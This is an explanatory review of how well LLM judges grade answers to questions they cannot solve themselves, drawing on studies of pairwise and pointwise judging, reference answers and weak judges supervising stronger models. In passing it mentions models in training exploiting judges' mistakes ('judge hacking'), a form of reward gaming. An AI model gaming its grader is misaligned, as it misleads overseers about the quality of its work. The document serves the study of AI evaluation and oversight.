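# Testing LLM judges on questions they cannot answer themselves

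## Why a judge's score says little on questions it can answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades the outputs of other models, or sometimes its own. The output being graded is the candidate response. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as evaluation by a language model against rules, criteria or preferences set beforehand, and lists grader, critic, verifier and reward model among the judge's roles.

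The most familiar use of LLM judges is ranking models. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) call for free-form answers that no simple program can mark, and expert markers are slow and expensive. Developers therefore have a judge score every model's answers and rank the models by their scores, a workflow that *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses. Judges also supply rewards during training, by scoring a model's responses so that training can make high-scoring ones more likely. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deals with judges in this role, where the trained model can learn the judge's mistakes. A more ambitious use is supervising systems stronger than the judge. A weaker but trusted model has to judge whether a stronger model's proof, program or advice is right, although it could not have produced that work itself.

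### How judges grade, and how researchers test them

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and either scores it or marks it correct or incorrect. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of LLM judges, describes the drawbacks of both formats. Pairwise judging is hard to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes.

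To test a judge, researchers collect responses whose quality they already know and count how often the judge's verdict matches the label. The result depends heavily on what the label records. Zheng and colleagues compared judges with human votes on which response people preferred. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with expert voters on 85% of the votes that were not ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But people don't vote only on correctness, and they can prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used labels of correctness instead. They combined 160 questions written by business and finance professionals with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the question set of Zheng and colleagues, and collected 1,200 answers from six models. Three annotators marked each answer. The researchers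 dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict, then tested judges on single answers and on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

A model's solve rate on a question is the share of its sampled answers that are correct. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may answer the same question correctly seven times in ten, a solve rate of 70%. Few-shot prompting means placing a few worked examples in the prompt before the question. The examples may be solved problems if the model is answering, or finished verdicts if it is judging. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sample verdicts, it returned the same verdict with the responses in reversed order 77.5% of the time, up from 65% without them. They caution that a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate.

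A reference answer is a trusted answer that the judge sees next to the candidate response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using one for factual tasks on which the judge may lack reliable knowledge. But Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15 of the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for those 40 MT-Bench questions. A good reference answer also changes the judge's task, because the judge only has to check whether two answers agree instead of finding its own standard.

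### Solve-and-compare

The obvious standard for scoring a model's answer is the judge's own answer. For example, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of judges that score a model's answers during training, includes a word problem about the populations of three towns. Willowdale has 2,000 people. Roseville has 500 fewer than three times that number, and Sun City has 1,000 more than twice Roseville's number. How many people live in Sun City?

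Suppose response A ends in 12,000 and response B in 6,500. A judge using solve-and-compare first calculates 3 × 2,000 − 500 = 5,500 for Roseville, then 2 × 5,500 + 1,000 = 12,000 for Sun City. It picks A because A's final answer matches its own. The verdict is right, but the judge never examined the reasoning in either response or found B's mistake, which was to add 1,000 to Roseville's population without doubling it first.

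The procedure can go wrong in two ways. If the judge doesn't subtract the 500, it gets 13,000, which matches neither response, so it has to guess. If it skips the doubling, it gets 6,500, which matches B, so it picks B with nothing to signal the mistake.

These cases are enough to compute how accurate solve-and-compare is on pairs. One response in each pair is correct, and the judge must choose once, with no ties. Let s be the chance that the judge solves the question, and let m be the chance that a wrong answer from the judge matches the wrong response in the pair.

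| The judge's own answer | Probability | Chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | s | 1 |
| Wrong, and the same as the wrong response | (1 − s)m | 0 |
| Wrong, and different from both responses | (1 − s)(1 − m) | 1/2 |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives

accuracy = s + (1 − s)(1 − m)/2.

A judge that solves 80% of the questions and never shares a mistake with the wrong response (s = 0.8, m = 0) scores 0.8 + 0.1, or 90%. If it solves none and never shares a mistake, it guesses every time and scores 50%. With s = 0 and m = 0.5 it scores 25%, because on half of the pairs its own wrong answer matches the wrong response and it picks that response. Accuracy falls below 50% whenever (1 − s)m is larger than s. For example, a judge that solves 30% of the questions and shares the candidate's mistake in half of its failures scores 47.5%.

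The 50% baseline applies only to a single forced choice. Krumdick and colleagues ran each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and counted a change of verdict as a tie. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both runs on a quarter of the pairs.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, reach the same formula while studying whether a judge can decide which revisions to keep as an optimiser repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's written instructions. They model the judge as a "latent solver", which accepts a response if and only if it matches the answer the judge would have reached itself. Their measure is the probability that a randomly drawn correct response outscores a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counting half. It equals (1 + c − ρ)/2, where c is the judge's chance of solving the question and ρ is the chance that its answer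 matches the incorrect response. With c = s and ρ = (1 − s)m, this is the pairwise accuracy above.

Their version also gives some idea of how large m might be. On a multiple-choice question with k options, a judge whose errors fall evenly over the wrong options has m = 1/(k − 1), and it beats chance only if it solves more than 1/k of the questions, the rate of blind guessing. In free-text answers, two independent errors rarely match, so m is close to 0 and accuracy is close to (1 + s)/2. But models that learned from similar data may well make similar mistakes, so Chen and colleagues treat their formula with evenly spread errors as an upper bound.

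Another reason to expect a large m is that an ordinary judge has both responses in its prompt, whereas the formula takes s and m as fixed before the judge sees them. Zheng and colleagues tried a prompt that told GPT-4 to answer the question independently before grading, but in many cases it repeated the exact mistake in a response it was grading. They then had GPT-4 answer in a separate run, without seeing the responses, and pasted that answer into the judging prompt as the reference. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the responses in both orders, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials under the default prompt, in 6 when it answered first in the same prompt, and in 3 when given its separately produced answer. Twenty trials are too few for a precise estimate, but the results are consistent with the idea that seeing the candidate responses biases the judge's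 own attempt.

### What a high score leaves open

A judge can score 90% on a set of pairs without any skill at judging beyond comparing two final answers. The formula gives this score for a model that solves 80% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. A judge that reads a derivation and finds the step that fails could also score 90%.

Suppose two judges each solve 80% of the questions and always judge those correctly. On the other 20%, the first guesses at random, so it is right half the time. The second finds the actual fault in the wrong response half the time and guesses otherwise, so it is right 75% of the time. Overall, the first scores 90% and the second 95%. The second has a skill that the first lacks entirely, but this raises its overall score by only five points, compared with 25 points on the questions that neither can solve.

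If a judge will only ever grade school arithmetic that it can do, an accurate solve-and-compare judge is a good judge, and how it reaches its verdicts doesn't matter. But a judge is least necessary in these cases, because a developer who trusts the judge's own answer could check the candidate against it with a simple program. Judges are most needed where the outputs exceed what they could have produced: when a benchmark compares models stronger than the judge, when training pushes a model past the judge's level, and when a weak model supervises a strong one. In these cases, s is low, and solve-and-compare performs at chance or worse. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges without a correct reference answer had high agreement with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

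Testing a judge on questions it cannot answer is awkward because the test still needs labels, so someone else must know which response is correct. Many questions in ordinary sets have known answers, but the judge can answer them too, and the stronger the judge, the more such questions there are.

### Checking can be easier than solving

Many people expect judges to reliably check answers to questions they cannot solve, and if they could, these concerns would matter little. Vossler and colleagues describe this expectation, the "generator-verifier gap", as part of the case for using LLM judges. The idea is that models can often evaluate an answer correctly even when they could not have generated it.

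Logic puzzles show why the idea is attractive. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built so that a program can mark every answer without a judge. It includes puzzles like this one. Three people stand in a line. Each has a different food (nectarine, garlic or cucumber), nationality (Chinese, Japanese or Thai) and hobby (magic tricks, filmmaking or puzzles). The garlic lover is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the one who does magic tricks. The Chinese person stands between the cucumber lover and the one who likes puzzles. What is the Thai person's hobby?

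A solver has to narrow down 216 possible line-ups, while someone given a complete line-up (garlic, Japanese, puzzles; then nectarine, Chinese, magic tricks; then cucumber, Thai, filmmaking) only has to check it against three clues. With five people and five attributes, there are about 25 billion possible line-ups, but checking one still takes a single pass through a somewhat longer list of clues.

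However, the puzzle is quick to check only if the response contains the whole line-up, and LiveBench requires only a one-word answer. A judge that sees only "filmmaking" can't check it against the clues without rebuilding the line-up, which means solving the puzzle. How much easier checking is than solving therefore depends on what the response includes, as well as on the question. Chen and colleagues limit their own model in a similar way. They accept that a judge can do better than its solving ability implies when it has a rubric or outside evidence, or when an easy local check is enough (the units, a boundary condition, one step of a proof).

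A judge won't necessarily carry out an easy check. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* includes a response that a model gave to the Sun City problem during training. The response gives 550 as the value of 3 × 2,000 − 500 and reaches an answer of 1,550. A weak judge accepted it, although subtracting 500 from 6,000 is enough to reject it without solving the problem. In a preliminary experiment on logic puzzles and competition mathematics, White and colleagues also found signs that models struggle to judge answers to questions they struggle to solve, though they don't consider the result definitive.

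Both accounts of what judges do predict a high score on questions the judge can solve. Their predictions differ on questions it can almost never solve, where s is close to 0. If the judge only solves the question and compares answers, its accuracy on pairs there cannot exceed 50% except by luck, and mistakes it shares with the responses will lower it. If it can check responses it couldn't have written, its accuracy should be clearly above 50%.

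## How far solving a question predicts judging it well

To test a judge on questions it cannot solve, researchers first need to know which questions those are. The simplest way to find out is to give the judge the questions without any candidate responses and mark its answers. The questions it answers correctly, along with their candidate responses, form its solved subset, and the rest form its unsolved subset. The researchers then compare the judge's verdicts with the labels in each subset separately. Each judge gets its own split because two judges rarely fail on exactly the same questions.

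White and colleagues ran a preliminary trial in 2024, and four larger studies followed in 2025. Two split each judge's results in this way, and the other two varied the judge, the model that wrote the response and the difficulty of the question.

### Agreement with experts on solved and unsolved questions

Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge solved from those it didn't without extra work, because their five judges were among the six models whose answers the annotators had marked. Their finance questions, called BFF-Bench, are hard enough that the models often fail. One asks how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April 2023 affects that year's accounts, given a payment of $3,000 when the lease starts and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The reference solution spreads the $21,000 total evenly over two years, charges nine months of it ($7,875) to 2023,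 and records the $4,875 not yet paid as an accrued expense. Annotators marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best on BFF-Bench, with 68.1% correct, and answered 75% of the 40 MT-Bench questions correctly. That leaves about 60 of the 200 questions in its unsolved subset.

They measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

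where p_o is the share of cases on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them returns each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives 0. On pairs without ties, with the correct response equally often in first and second place, a κ of 0.30 means that the judge picks the correct response 65% of the time, and a κ of 0.78 means 89%. These are the results on 604 pairs, with three kinds of reference answer:

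| Judge | Subset | No reference | Judge's own answer | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Solved | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| | Unsolved | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Solved | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Unsolved | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Solved | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| | Unsolved | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Solved | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| | Unsolved | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
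| Yi 1.5 34B | Solved | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | Unsolved | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agrees less with the experts on the questions it failed, and Phi 4 drops to roughly chance. The same pattern holds for verdicts on single responses, where Llama 3.3 70B's agreement falls from 0.61 to 0.13. Yi 1.5 34B's agreement barely changes (0.23 to 0.18) because it judges poorly both on questions it solved and on those it failed.

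The last column shows that Llama 3.3 70B, once given a correct reference, judges the questions it failed as well as those it solved. This is evidence that the gap doesn't come mainly from responses to hard questions being harder to mark, perhaps because they are longer or messier. The weaker judges still have a gap of 0.15 to 0.21 with a correct reference, so the difficulty of marking probably plays some part for them.

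A good reference can also outweigh a large difference in ability between judges. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, judged the same responses better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o did without one. On pairs, the small model scored 0.78 and 0.63 on its two subsets, against 0.78 and 0.30 for GPT-4o. It doesn't seem to matter much whether a human wrote the reference. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references.

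A κ of 0.30 or 0.39 on unsolved pairs doesn't prove that a judge can check work it couldn't have produced. Four of the five judges are above chance on their unsolved pairs, and solve-and-compare predicts at best chance on questions a judge can never solve. But a question counts as unsolved here if the judge failed on a single sampled answer, and a model that fails once may well succeed on the next attempt. For example, a judge that solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time will fail 30% of them on a single attempt, but would solve 57% of those on a second attempt. If its mistakes never match the wrong response, solve-and-compare would then score 78% on this "unsolved" subset.

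The design also has a flaw that exaggerates the gap. The judges were also candidates, so the data include each judge's own responses, which are always correct in the solved subset and always wrong in the unsolved one. A judge that favours its own answers will therefore score better on solved questions than on unsolved ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models.

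### Why a large gap can go with a weak correlation

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by using different models as candidates and judges. Three relatively weak models (Ministral 8B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1) wrote the responses, and eleven judges marked each one correct or incorrect. The questions came from 21 tasks, 100 from each. Fourteen tasks are subjects from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and three consist of arithmetic word problems, including the widely used GSM8K. In the other four, the candidate had to pick which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and the judge had to say whether the candidate picked correctly.

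They scored the judges with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) and recall (the share of correct responses that the judge accepts). On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.75% on its solved subset and 32.74% on its unsolved subset. All eleven judges scored lower on their unsolved subsets, with gaps from 31.5 points for Gemma 3 4B to 56.0 for Llama 3.1 405B. On MT-Bench's writing questions, one of the preference tasks, the gaps ranged from 35 to 84 points. The GSM8K results are of little use here because strong judges fail so few of the 100 questions that a few verdicts determine their scores on the unsolved subset, which range from 0% to 91% across judges.

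On MMLU-Pro, the judge with the highest F1 on its own unsolved subset was Gemma 3 4B, the smallest of the eleven, at 54.89%. It probably fails many fairly easy questions that the candidates answered correctly, and F1 tends to rise with the share of correct responses. Its score therefore probably doesn't mean that it is the best at judging questions beyond its own ability.

Lin and colleagues therefore divided each subset again, by whether the candidate was correct. The judges did best when the candidate was correct, whether or not they had solved the question themselves. They did much worse when they had solved the question and the candidate had not. In these cases even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only around 60% on MMLU-Pro, and no judge scored above 44% on the writing questions. Lin and colleagues call these scores F1 in the text but accuracy in the chart's caption. The figures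 presumably measure how often the judge rejected a wrong response, since ordinary F1 would be zero when no response is correct.

This weakness is surprising if judges solve the question and compare answers, because a judge that has the right answer should always reject a wrong one. The prompt told the judges to solve the question independently first. But they attempted this with the candidate's response in view, and they leaned heavily towards accepting it. The share of responses they called correct exceeded the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro and 23 to 36 points on the writing questions.

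A lean towards acceptance can produce a gap between the solved and unsolved subsets on its own. Questions that the judge can solve tend to be questions that the candidate can solve too, so the solved subset contains more correct responses, and a judge that accepts most things will be right about most of them. To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each response, let G be 1 if the judge solved the question itself, J be 1 if its verdict was right, and A be 1 if the candidate was correct, with each variable 0 otherwise. If r is the ordinary correlation between two of these variables, the correlation between solving and judging with the candidate's correctness held fixed is

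r_GJ|A = (r_GJ − r_GA · r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)).

An invented example illustrates the formula. A judge solves half of the questions, and the candidate answers 80% of those correctly and 20% of the others. The judge accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects only 20% of wrong ones, whether or not it solved the question. Its verdicts are still right 76% of the time on solved questions and 34% on unsolved ones, and its F1 falls from 86% to 35%, almost as far as Llama's. The entire gap comes from the different mix of correct and incorrect responses. The plain correlation r_GJ is 0.42, which equals the product of r_GA (0.60) and r_JA (0.70), so the partial correlation is zero.

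Across eleven judges and three datasets, 25 of the 33 partial correlations between solving a question and judging it well were below 0.3, and the other eight were between 0.3 and 0.5. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, the correlation was 0.28. Lin and colleagues describe the link as weak and conclude that judging ability is "largely independent" of the ability to answer.

A correlation of 0.28 is too large to support the conclusion that solving and judging are independent. Between two yes-or-no variables that each split evenly, it means a difference of 28 percentage points, such as 64% right verdicts on solved questions against 36% on unsolved ones. The partial correlation also averages over correct and incorrect candidates, so it understates any effect that is confined to one of them. When Lin and colleagues compared whole models instead of single questions, the better solvers were generally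 the better judges. The JudgeBench paper, which introduced a benchmark of response pairs for testing judges, had reported the same pattern. The F1 gap therefore overstates the link between solving and judging, but a link remains after controlling for the mix of correct and incorrect candidates.

### What changes when the judge uses its own answer as the reference

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave each judge a reference answer that the judge itself had produced separately, as Zheng and colleagues had done with GPT-4. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 now exceeded 0.5.

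Scores improved most where judges had done badly, on questions that the judge answered correctly and the candidate answered wrongly. On MMLU-Pro, these scores rose from a range of 0.46 to 0.75 to a range of 0.78 to 0.97. Performance got worse on the unsolved subset, because a judge with a wrong reference will reject correct responses that disagree with it. Overall, performance on MMLU-Pro improved only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ on other datasets.

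The higher correlation follows almost automatically from the procedure, which has the judge solve the question and then compare answers. The link is clearest in the preference tasks, where the answer is nearly always one of two options. There, a judge that solves the question correctly also gives the right verdict, while one that picks the wrong option accepts it and rejects the right one. For Llama 3.1 405B on the writing questions, the partial correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.93. With more options, a judge whose own answer is wrong can still correctly reject a candidate that made a different mistake, which probably explains why the same judge reached only 0.57 on MMLU-Pro.

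Lin and colleagues recommend the method partly because it lets developers choose a judge by its score on an ordinary benchmark. Choosing this way is sensible when the judge can solve most of the questions it will grade. When the judge can't solve them, the method makes its failures easier to predict but doesn't reduce how often they happen.

The same trade-off appears in the pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues. With its own answer as reference, GPT-4o rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had not. The pattern was less regular for verdicts on single responses. There, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.61 to 0.54 on solved questions and rose from 0.13 to 0.23 on unsolved ones, though these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

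### Separating the question, the candidate and the judge

Questions that one judge fails are usually hard for other models too. Comparing how well a judge does on questions it can and cannot solve therefore mixes its ability with the difficulty of the questions, and doesn't account for which model made the mistakes it has to catch. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated these factors. The study used fifteen models (GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters), each as both candidate and judge. The 4,444 questions cover mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language.

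Zhou and colleagues had each model answer each question 64 times to get a solve rate, and defined a question's difficulty by the average solve rate of all fifteen models. For judging, they kept eight responses per model and question, four correct and four incorrect where the samples allowed it. They measured sensitivity, the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, separately from specificity, the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. Neither measure depends directly on how many of the responses are correct, and a judge can't score well on both just by accepting most responses, as it can on F1.

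#### Difficulty of the question

Judges rejected more of the correct responses as questions became harder, but their ability to reject incorrect responses showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

Solve-and-compare would produce this pattern. A judge that gets its own answer wrong will reject a correct response because the two don't match. It will still reject most incorrect responses, since they rarely contain the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues looked for direct evidence by having another language model check the reasoning that judges write before giving a verdict. On hard questions, it found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of false rejections. This is some of the best evidence that judges solve and compare, but it leaves about 60% of the false rejections without that explanation, and the count depends on how reliably the other model identified mistakes.

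#### Strength of the candidate

The stronger the model that wrote a wrong response, the less likely judges were to reject it. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only questions on which every candidate gave at least one wrong response. The trend held in all three subject areas and for nearly every judge. Sensitivity changed much less and was mostly above 70%, whichever model wrote the response.

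Their case studies suggest a reason. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes visible on the surface. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the response looks wrong. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model count surface errors, it found fewer in stronger models' responses.

This is a problem when using test results to predict how a judge will supervise a stronger model. Lin and colleagues deliberately chose weak candidates and strong judges. If their judges struggled to reject the mistakes of an 8-billion-parameter model, they would probably have done worse with a candidate stronger than themselves, even on questions of the same difficulty.

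#### Strength of the judge

To compare judges, Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for guessing. Over all questions, it rose almost in a straight line with the judge's own solve rate. The picture changed when they grouped the questions by difficulty:

- On questions of medium difficulty, with an average solve rate between 40% and 50%, better solvers were better judges, with a correlation above 0.9 across models.
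- On easy questions (80% to 90%), the judges improved steadily until their own solve rate reached about 90%, after which small gains in solving went with large gains in judging.
- On hard questions (10% to 30%), better solving helped very little. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65%, and in the other two areas there was no improvement at all. In ordinary-language reasoning, the judges fell below 50%, which means that they accepted wrong responses more often than correct ones.

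Solve-and-compare can account for the 65% in mathematics without any separate ability to check hard work. A judge that accepts only responses matching its own answer has a sensitivity of s, its chance of solving the question. Its specificity is 1 − (1 − s)m, where m is the chance that its wrong answer matches the wrong response. The mean of the two is (1 + s − (1 − s)m)/2, the same as the judge's accuracy on pairs. With s = 0.3 and m = 0, this comes to 65%. A stronger judge could plausibly solve 30% of the questions in this band, even though the average model solves fewer. The scores below 50% fit the formula if judges often share the candidate's mistakes, but they could have other causes.

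Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a stronger judge is worth paying for when it filters a candidate's answers. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy questions, on very hard ones, and with strong candidates. Neither judge improved the answers by much in any of these cases, so the small gap between them is only weak evidence in favor of small judges.

### Resemblance between judge and candidate

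The result depends on how similar the judge and the candidate are, as well as on how capable each is. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 models from seven families on nine datasets. A family is a series of related models from one developer, such as Qwen3. They compared how models judged their own answers, answers from other members of their family, and answers from other families.

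Better solvers were generally more accurate judges. But when they judged their own answers or those of their family, they also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones than weaker solvers did. With answers from other families, they accepted a slightly smaller share. To measure resemblance more directly, Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of twelve models into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, then compared each judge's vectors with each candidate's. Judges accepted more wrong answers from candidates whose vectors were closer to their own, even when the two models came from different families.

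In the formula, resemblance seems to raise m. If so, a judge's m and its accuracy on questions it can't solve would both vary with which model wrote the responses. Resemblance may also partly explain Qwen2.5-72B's low specificity on responses from Qwen3-32B, since both models come from the same developer.

Lu and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. They propose "verifier gain" instead, which is the share of accepted responses that are correct minus the share of all the candidate's responses that are correct. If a candidate is right 60% of the time and the responses a judge accepts are right 75% of the time, the gain is 15 points. They tested the measure on 144 pairings of candidate and judge, letting the candidate retry up to ten times until the judge accepted an answer. Verifier gain predicted well how much the candidate's accuracy improved.

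By this measure, models gained least from judging themselves, and better solvers did not gain more than worse ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that recent reasoning models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This explanation is plausible, but a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

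### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Across the nine datasets, Lu and colleagues found that judging accuracy was generally higher on tasks that were easier for models to solve. As in the results of Lin and colleagues, the mix of correct and incorrect responses may partly explain this. Most responses to an easy task are correct, so a judge that accepts readily will score well.

Judges did better than solving accuracy would suggest on Sudoku, on 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula), and on two sets of school mathematics problems, GSM8K and the AIME competition problems. These tasks also gave the largest verifier gains. Judges did less well, relative to solving accuracy, on matrix multiplication and on questions that depend on knowledge of science, social science or everyday facts.

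In the two logic tasks, as in the LiveBench puzzle when the response gives the whole line-up, the judge can check a complete solution against the rules. But a judge that doesn't know a fact usually can't recover it from a response that gets it wrong. These results are the best sign in the four studies that judges can sometimes check more than they can solve. However, Lu and colleagues averaged over all the questions in each task, so their figures don't show how much of the advantage comes from questions the judge couldn't answer itself.

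## Where judging and solving come apart

Average scores on solved and unsolved subsets can hide individual questions that a model solves but misjudges, or judges correctly but fails to solve. To find these, researchers record whether the model answers each question correctly on its own and whether it judges responses to that question correctly. Each question then falls into one of four groups.

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
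|---|---|---|
| Judge solves the question | Solve-and-compare is enough to explain it | The judge could find the answer but didn't make use of it |
| Judge fails the question | The judge checked the responses, relied on a surface cue or guessed | Unsurprising if the judge relies on its own answer |

A test set limited to questions the judge fails is meant to measure how often the judge gives correct verdicts on questions it cannot solve, but it counts lucky guesses as correct. It also leaves out all the cases where the judge can solve the question but gives the wrong verdict, and these cases are common.

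### Misjudging questions the judge can solve

Zheng and colleagues noticed in 2023 that GPT-4 misjudged answers to an elementary mathematics question that it solved when asked separately. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 had a similar weakness.

Oh and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, found the same failure with simple facts. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 short-answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, then judged each other's answers and those of a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. The researchers marked all the answers by hand. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that the actor Nigel Hawthorne was born in Coventry, but marked the same answer incorrect when judging.

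Based on counts from Oh and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts were right 79% of the time on questions it had solved itself, and GPT-3.5's were right 77% of the time. GPT-4 accepted 79% of correct answers and rejected 80% of wrong ones, while GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of correct answers but rejected only 32% of wrong ones. Some of GPT-4's false rejections may reflect a stricter standard than the researchers used, because Vicuna often followed its answer with invented quiz questions, which the researchers ignored when marking.

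Sun and colleagues call this failure the "solve-to-judge gap" and measured it on pairs of responses. The gap is the share of questions a model solves on its own for which it fails to pick the correct response from the pair. They tested twelve models on pairs from MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options). Averaged over the three sets, the models' gaps ranged from 13.9% to 37.3%. Guessing would give a gap of 50%, so the model with the largest gap, Qwen2.5-7B, was only about 13 points better than chance at judging questions it had solved.

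In one of their examples, the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of the point that must be on the graph of y = f(x). Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Response B solves it this way. Response A also finds that f(8) = 2, but then halves the x-coordinate of the original point, gets (2, 2) and answers 4. Qwen2.5-7B answers 10 when asked to solve the problem. As a judge, it picks A, describing A as "appropriately adjusting the coordinates" and B's point as not following from the given steps.

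Sun and colleagues also report how often each model solved the questions and how often it judged the pairs correctly. Together with the gap, these figures are enough to work out all four combinations. Here they are for Qwen2.5-7B and for a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, as percentages of all pairs:

| Judge | Questions | Solved, right verdict | Solved, wrong verdict | Failed, right verdict | Failed, wrong verdict |
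|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 35 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| | MATH | 44 | 22 | 23 | 11 |
| | GPQA | 18 | 14 | 33 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 32B | MMLU-Pro | 68 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| | MATH | 85 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| | GPQA | 54 | 18 | 12 | 16 |

On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 66% of the pairs whose question it had solved and 68% of those whose question it had failed, so solving the question made no visible difference to its accuracy as a judge. The judging prompt may be part of the reason, since it had the model begin by comparing the two responses and contained no instruction to solve the problem.

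The GPQA figures probably exaggerate the gap. With four options, guessing solves 25% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 32%. A model that knew 9% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 32%, and about 70% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. If it judged the questions it had guessed at chance, its gap on the questions it knew would be about 31% instead of the reported 44.5%, close to the 33.7% Qwen2.5-7B had on each of the other two sets.

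### Teaching a judge to use its own answer

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well while judging than when solving is their only task. To test how much the missing answer matters, they put the correct answer in the judging prompt. Qwen2.5-7B's judging accuracy rose from 66.8% to 94.1% on MATH and from 51.0% to 75.2% on GPQA. Lacking the answer therefore accounts for most of its errors on MATH, but on GPQA it still misjudged a quarter of the pairs even when given the answer.

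Their training method, also called S2J, has the judge write its own solution before giving a verdict. Half of the reward is for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. When a question has no definite answer, as in creative writing, a separate reward model scores the solution instead. After training on 20,000 pairs, Qwen2.5-7B's average gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1%. Rewarding only the verdict reduced it to 30.4%, and rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%. Getting better at solving questions apparently isn't enough to teach a judge to use its solutions when judging. But part of the improvement could come from the new prompt, because the untrained model wasn't told to solve the question first.

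This kind of training makes a judge better at solve-and-compare, so it may do harm on questions the judge can't solve, as using the judge's own answers as references did in the study by Lin and colleagues. *RankAlign* (2025) goes further and treats any mismatch between the answers a model gives and those it accepts as an inconsistency to remove. It measures the correlation between the model's confidence in an answer when generating it and when checking it. Training the model to bring the two closer reduced the mismatch by 31.8% on average. But a perfectly consistent model would also accept its own mistakes, so a judge needs some inconsistency to grade correctly on questions it answers wrongly.

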